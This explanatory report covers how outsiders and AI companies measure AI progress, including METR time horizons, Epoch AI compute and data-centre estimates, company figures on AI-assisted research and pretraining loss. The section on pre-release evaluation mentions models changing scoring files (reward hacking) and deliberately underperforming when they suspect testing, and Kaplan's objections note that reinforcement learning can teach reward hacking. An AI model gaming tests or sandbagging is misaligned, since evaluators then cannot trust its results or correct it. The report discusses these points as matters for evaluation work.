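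Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models still improved on the design task. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably be acceptable without being good enough for METR to use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

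*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically. They therefore had the same bias as the ECI towards work that companies can easily train models to do. Training models to choose research directions is harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. AI would need both kinds of skill to take over AI research.

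Judgement is also much harder to measure. Software can score a thousand runs overnight, but experts need time to read each evaluation design and may disagree about it. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" cannot be converted into hours, so nobody can say how many doublings separate it from "clearly below". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Ten days after the update, METR published a trial of another measure, which tests people and AI together. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had up to eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8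 times.

Counting only active human time addresses a problem METR had in its trials of developer productivity. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. The new method also doesn't require an estimate of how long the task would take without AI. But it measures only the difference between two models, and so far only on one task, whose result a computer can easily measure. METR would need many different tasks to use it as an indicator of research in general.

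### Criticisms and replies

Many critics object that the tasks are too narrow. METR responded in July 2025 with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which estimated horizons from other benchmarks. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, and these doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

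This is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular number of hours. Most of these benchmarks also consist of neatly specified questions, so they cannot show whether progress carries over to messier work. METR has found that its agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

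The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about internal tasks with METR-style horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. METR had not measured these long horizons, and Naam accepts that the conversion from the ECI is questionable. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible.

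Naam's point about growth is more troubling for METR. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A large gap in levels would be compatible with METR's findings in other fields if both horizons grew at a similar rate. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the matter, especially since employees may give a better model harder work. If the difference in growth persists for another year or two, the time horizon will be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at real research.

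Statisticians have also questioned human time as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The longest horizons METR measured passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so the graph may exaggerate how much models improved in that period.

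The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the context that professionals normally have. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

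The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were half their true values, correcting them would double every horizon but leave the growth rate the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who attempted which task, and asked METR for it.

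A company could also train its models on work that resembles METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of these tasks are public, and that the original set had few tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. Extra training in cybersecurity could have raised a model's horizon without improving it much at anything else. The larger set of January 2026 made this harder, but the shortage is now among the longest tasks, the range where the newest models' horizons fall.

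### What access METR needs

To measure a model that is already on sale, METR needs little more than the access a customer has, but it uses a very large number of tokens. It runs each of 228 tasks six times, for a total of more than 1,300 runs, some of them long. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. For open-weight models, METR has to find a hosting company that will not keep its data, because many of the tasks are private.

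Outside bodies can lose even product access to a model. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on its old graph, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. An outside body can keep a long series consistent only if it can still run the old models, and the companies decide how long those models stay available.

METR needs the company's cooperation and enough time to test a model before its release. The runs could in theory take about a day, but METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and staff have to review suspicious results. If a company allows only a few days, METR has to run fewer tasks or do less checking. Running fewer tasks widens the confidence interval. Having less time to adjust the set-up can make a model look weaker than it is,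 while reward hacking that goes undetected can make it look stronger.

The model's written reasoning helps evaluators with this checking. A record of its actions may show that it changed a file used for scoring, but its reasoning can show whether it meant to cheat or misunderstood the instructions. The reasoning may also show that the model suspected it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Companies often give customers only a summary of this text, so an evaluator may need special permission to read it in full, and even the full text can leave out the model's real reasons.

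The result of METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 was very different from a point on METR's time-horizon graph. By 23 September 2026, more than six weeks before it published its summary, METR (2026) had concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this conclusion mainly on one task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is named after a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR took no payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the text first.

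## Estimating chips, data centres and training computation from public records

The ECI and the time horizon measure what AI models can do. Outsiders also estimate the resources used to build them, especially training compute. They can do this without access to the models, because chip makers report their sales and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Estimating the training compute of a particular model is difficult because a company also uses its chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it rarely says how many it used to train that model.

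Epoch AI publishes many of these estimates. According to its *Making sense of AI*, the organisation grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on AI models in 2021.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. This gives

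training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models only the active parameters count in the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies a more detailed version of this count to the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The total is about 7 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 14 million times as large.

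The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that peak. The total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. If only a third of the chips were used for training and the rest for serving customers, the total would fall to about 10^26, but the building would look the same from outside.

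Chip makers publish peak speeds, but AI companies usually don't disclose how many chips they used, how long the training run lasted or what share of peak speed the chips reached. Epoch AI puts that share at 30% to 50% for most large runs, since chips sit idle while data moves between them. Companies also seldom state the number format. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate of training computation. The first method avoids these problems, but it requires the number of parameters and training tokens, which companies with closed models also tend to withhold.

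Even a fairly open company leaves out some of the details needed to estimate training computation. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. To estimate the total at 8.1 × 10^21 operations, Epoch had to assume that the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 30% of their peak speed.

When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If it is three times as efficient, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch tries to reduce this error by using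 reference models with similar efficiency. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two.

Epoch labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 therefore has an interval from about 10^25 to 10^28. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

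### Counting chips and data centres

Chips are easier to count in total than by training run. Listed chip makers report revenue every quarter, and dividing it by an estimated price gives a rough number of chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, growing more than the number of chips because the newer ones are faster.

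To find out where chips go, Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports, company announcements, permit databases and satellite images. In one case it describes, researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and found a large area of cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Large AI data centres usually have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish them from warehouses.

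Researchers also use the cooling units to estimate a site's IT power, the power available to its computing equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how many chips it can run. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how capacity relates to features such as the number and size of fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch used the model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

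Air-quality permits provide a separate check. Data centres normally need them because diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permits may list the number of generators and their power. However, some sites have much less backup power than they use at their peak, and building plans change. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

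The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 1,450 including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s. Epoch often has to infer which chips a site contains from what its owner was buying at the time.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Four of the largest were:

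| Data centre | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the most power but about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2, because the sites use different chips.

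Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger errors can happen when researchers misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres are also difficult to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

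The list's coverage is less certain than the size of individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that the list includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, though the method also works in countries where companies and governments disclose less. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

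Other organisations can learn from Epoch's published methods and criticise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts them with those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to its own satellite-based model. But the paper notes that Epoch does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

### Why a data centre's size says little about a model

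Epoch can estimate the size of a data centre much more precisely than the size of a training run. It often does not even know which company uses a site. For example, it lists the user of Google's Omaha data centre as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Cloud companies also often keep their agreements with AI developers secret.

Even if a data centre's user were known, the possible size of a training run there would still range widely. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 operations in about 32 hours and almost 7 × 10^27 in 90 days. The size of the site therefore sets an upper limit on a training run, but the actual run could easily be a hundred times smaller.

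Outsiders can't tell from a company's total spending how much computation it used to train a particular model. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent. At 40% of peak, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest could have gone on experiments, other models or answering customers' questions. Only the company knows how the spending was split, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a snapshot of how it allocates its computation.

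### Anthropic's correction in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its training compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post mainly about pretraining loss, that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. He wrote that public estimates for these models had typically been too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed the same limit that day.

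The limit covers all of a model's training, including the reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Pretraining alone must therefore have used even less. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of AI companies' hardware, points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

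Nesov had guessed that training models in the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimates to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens then gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

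Neither assumption had to change much. The parameter count fell by less than a third, but it affects the total twice, because Nesov assumes that a larger model also trains on more tokens. Nesov also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimated hardware only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The new figures are still guesses chosen to fit Anthropic's limit, and other combinations would fit it too.

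An error of this size is well within the range that Epoch gives for its speculative estimates. But random errors would be too low about as often as too high, and Kaplan described errors that mostly went in one direction. There had been earlier signs of this. In March 2025, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

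Two common assumptions would push estimates upwards: that a company devotes most of its best cluster to one model, and that training runs keep growing at their old rate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke the pattern of growth in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Estimates based on benchmark scores will also be too high if they don't allow for recent improvements in efficiency.

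Kaplan's remark concerned public estimates in general, and it is unclear how far it applies to Epoch's. Early news reports of his post included no response from Epoch. But one of Epoch's projections now looks doubtful. Epoch identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10^26 operations, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If other companies' models resemble Anthropic's, the true number could be much lower. Epoch could find out how biased its estimates are if companies released exact totals, even for models they no longer sell.

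### What the error means for algorithmic progress

Models improve because developers use more computation and because they use it more efficiently. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress. They usually cannot observe it directly, so they estimate how much capability has grown and subtract the growth that extra computation would explain. If they overestimate the computation used to train newer models, they will underestimate algorithmic progress.

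In a December 2025 paper that also supplied the method for the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a year-old model with about a sixth of the computation. Suppose an older model used 6 × 10^26 operations, and a year later a new model reaches the same capability with an estimated 10^26. The estimated gain is sixfold, but if the new model actually used a third of the estimated computation, the gain was eighteenfold.

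The effect on the annual rate depends on how quickly the error built up. If estimates were accurate at the start and three times too high after T years, the true rate would be

6 × 3^(1/T) a year.

This gives 18 if the error appeared within one year, about 10 over two years and about 9 over three. If outsiders had overstated every model by the same factor, the error would cancel out and the rate would still be six.

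The error could also change how important chips appear. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year after 2018. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 27-fold annual increase in computation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 54% of that growth. If computation had grown only 1.5-fold in the latest year, efficiency would have had to grow eighteenfold to produce the same improvement, and algorithms would account for 88%. Kaplan likewise concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, though he called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

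His disclosure does not show that the sixfold estimate was wrong, because Ho and colleagues published it before the 2026 models came out. The danger is greater for anyone who extends their analysis using public estimates for 2026. Researchers could instead use open-weight models, whose parameters they can count and whose developers often report the number of training tokens. But this would measure progress at those developers, which may differ from progress at Anthropic or OpenAI.

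Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from computation spent on a different model. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the computation total for Opus 4.8 would leave out some of the computation that contributed to it, and its training would look more efficient than it was.

A single annual rate of algorithmic progress is also misleading because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Part of the technique's benefit appears only once developers have more chips, so dividing the credit between algorithm and hardware is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson asks AI companies to publish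 data that would help separate the two.

Faster algorithmic progress would also make public records less useful for monitoring AI. backslashN worries that proposed international agreements depend on watching large computing clusters, and some laws use 10^26 operations as a threshold. Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that with the improvements of 2026 a developer could match it with 10^26.

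If efficiency then improved sixfold in a year, the training computation required would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could complete that training in 90 days with about 5,400 H100s, which need roughly 8 MW of IT power. Epoch says it may miss many data centres below 100 MW.

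## What AI companies publish about their own progress

Outsiders cannot tell from satellite images or chip sales how much of a company's research is now done by AI, so they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released figures on this in the second half of 2026.

The figures concern recursive self-improvement, a term with two meanings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which Anthropic says it has not achieved. Others use it for any process in which AI helps build later AI systems, a definition that already covers every company whose researchers use coding agents.

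### The main figures of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced three measurements: how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company put Claude's share of research and development at about a quarter. The second measurement covers people's ability to intervene in what agents do on Anthropic's systems, which matters more as agents take on more of the work. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the numbers, which it expects to shift if companies agree to slow down together.

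OpenAI had published its own figures earlier that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The ratio counts running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt add as much to it as eight hours spent on a successful one.

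OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It updated this method for a second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

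Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

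A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. If research gets harder every year, AI may contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. Releasing models more often also doesn't mean that capability is growing faster, since each new model may improve less on the last. But Kavukcuoglu gave no number that would show whether anything had changed since October.

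### Different tasks, denominators and baselines

These figures look like answers to the same question, but each company counts something different.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Published September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time compared with people's working time | Mid-August 2026 |
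| OpenAI | 46% | Tasks of two to four human hours, among those given to agents, that agents finished unaided | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | About 12% | Code changes that needed no person to steer or contribute | Published October 2026 |

A single team could produce very different percentages from the same results. Suppose it has 100 tasks and gives agents the 50 easiest, which would each take a person two hours. The other 50 would each take eight hours. If the agents finish 23 tasks unaided, they have completed 46% of the tasks they received, 23% of all tasks, and about 9% of the team's work measured in human hours.

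News coverage can omit the denominator. The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says that agents complete "46% of multi-hour research jobs", but the figure covers only two-to-four-hour jobs that researchers chose to give to an agent.

The choice of tasks also affects trends within one company. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring training runs, where OpenAI reported a 79% success rate, and half were writing code to serve models, where it reported 25%, the average would be 52%. If researchers then learned to use agents mainly for monitoring, and it made up 80% of tasks, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The average can also understate improvement, because researchers may give better agents harder work. OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

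A further problem is that in September OpenAI left out every task whose outcome its classifier could not determine. If the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and half of those succeeded, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably also easier for agents, so the published rates may be too high.

Even if all companies used the same measure, their results would depend on the baseline. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold on the ECI, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from large-scale training of reasoning models, which OpenAI had started earlier, rather than from the help of coding agents. If both companies took 2025 as their baseline, Anthropic would report a large acceleration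 and OpenAI might report none, even if both had made the same kind of advance.

### Asking the staff

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. OpenAI's November report included a hypothetical question about what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computation or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes. These answers show that researchers value the tools highly, but they are weaker evidence of how much more research gets done, because nobody had to make the trade or had seen how a team performed after making it.

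The best-known reason to distrust such answers is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

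The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The 19% slowdown is now only of historical interest, because the study had few developers, they knew their projects extremely well, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their misjudgment of the effect is more relevant to the surveys of 2026. They had done the tasks themselves, with and without AI, and still believed that AI had sped them up.

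METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the problems it had. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

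Randomised trials are getting harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so companies rely more on asking people how much it helps them. The answers depend on the question. If asked about speed, people may imagine doing the same tasks without AI, but they do different tasks when they have it. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for twenty extra charts that would have taken two days to draw by hand. That would count as two days saved, even though the researcher would never have drawn most of the charts. Asking about the value of the work would give a much lower figure.

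In May 2026, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the overly coarse answer options. It also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". One response matters in a small survey. Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all say no to a question, as many as 14% of the whole staff might say yes, at the 95% confidence level.

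METR also pointed out that AI might speed research up substantially, and add to the risk, long before it could automate all of it. Anthropic's argument had considered only whether AI could automate research, and a better survey would not have closed that gap. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other indicators that would give earlier warning. Staff polls were again part of the evidence when METR worked inside the company that autumn.

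### Pretraining loss as a common measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in November 2026 that needs neither surveys nor a classifier. Pretraining loss is a number that developers already calculate during the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. For each token in a passage the model has not seen, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is

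loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 2, because the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

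Loss has no maximum score like the 100% on a benchmark, and it falls fairly predictably as developers use more computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computation, if developers used it well. Loss also falls when developers find more efficient methods. A limit on loss would therefore still apply to a company that reached the same capability with a fraction of the computation, whereas a limit of 10^26 operations would not.

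Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models and argued that companies should use the measure to set shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

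Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data on the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Several things could have distorted the curve. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and admits the sample is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Others point out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. That change, in 2024, could have shifted the early part of the curve but would not explain a bend in 2026. A more serious possibility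 is that recent models were trained on more code resembling OpenAI's, so they predict the sample better without predicting text in general any better. Measuring the same models on several kinds of text would help to settle this.

Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started falling quickly with GPT-5.3. If this bend is real, OpenAI's pretraining started to improve much faster in 2026, and test scores alone, including the ECI, would not show this. The ECI had sped up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but loss did not show that acceleration.

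### Kaplan's three objections

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. His first objection was that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

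The difference was larger among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of the ECI, while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, so a ranking by loss would have made it the most capable, but it scored 12 points below o3.

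The differences in loss are also small in absolute terms. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.904 to 0.876 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 40.5% to 41.6%. Nobody can reliably predict what new abilities such a change will bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

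Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change the number without changing the model's abilities much, by altering the training data or the test's format. His third was that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous because, for example, it can teach a model reward hacking. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

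The last two objections apply mainly to using loss as a limit. A company that uses loss only to plan its research has no reason to distort it, and could lose money by misleading itself. Pachocki's proposal included measurements besides loss, so the Sonnet example bears on which ones to include. Kaplan wants several indicators, among them a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and others. Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice, since any limit most hurts the company that reaches it first.

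No one can use the two published curves to tell which company is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models on different text, and some text is much easier to predict. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first wrongly looks better. As Faisal reports, only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A statement such as "seven times as fast as before" does not depend on the units, though it still depends on the text.

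An outside body could remove most of these differences by writing a new passage, keeping it secret, and measuring loss per character instead of per token. It would need the probabilities that each model assigns before reinforcement learning. Customers generally can't get these for closed models, so the companies would have to give the evaluator access or run the test themselves.

### Outside tests of AI research

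Outsiders can test whether models can do research by giving them a research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%.

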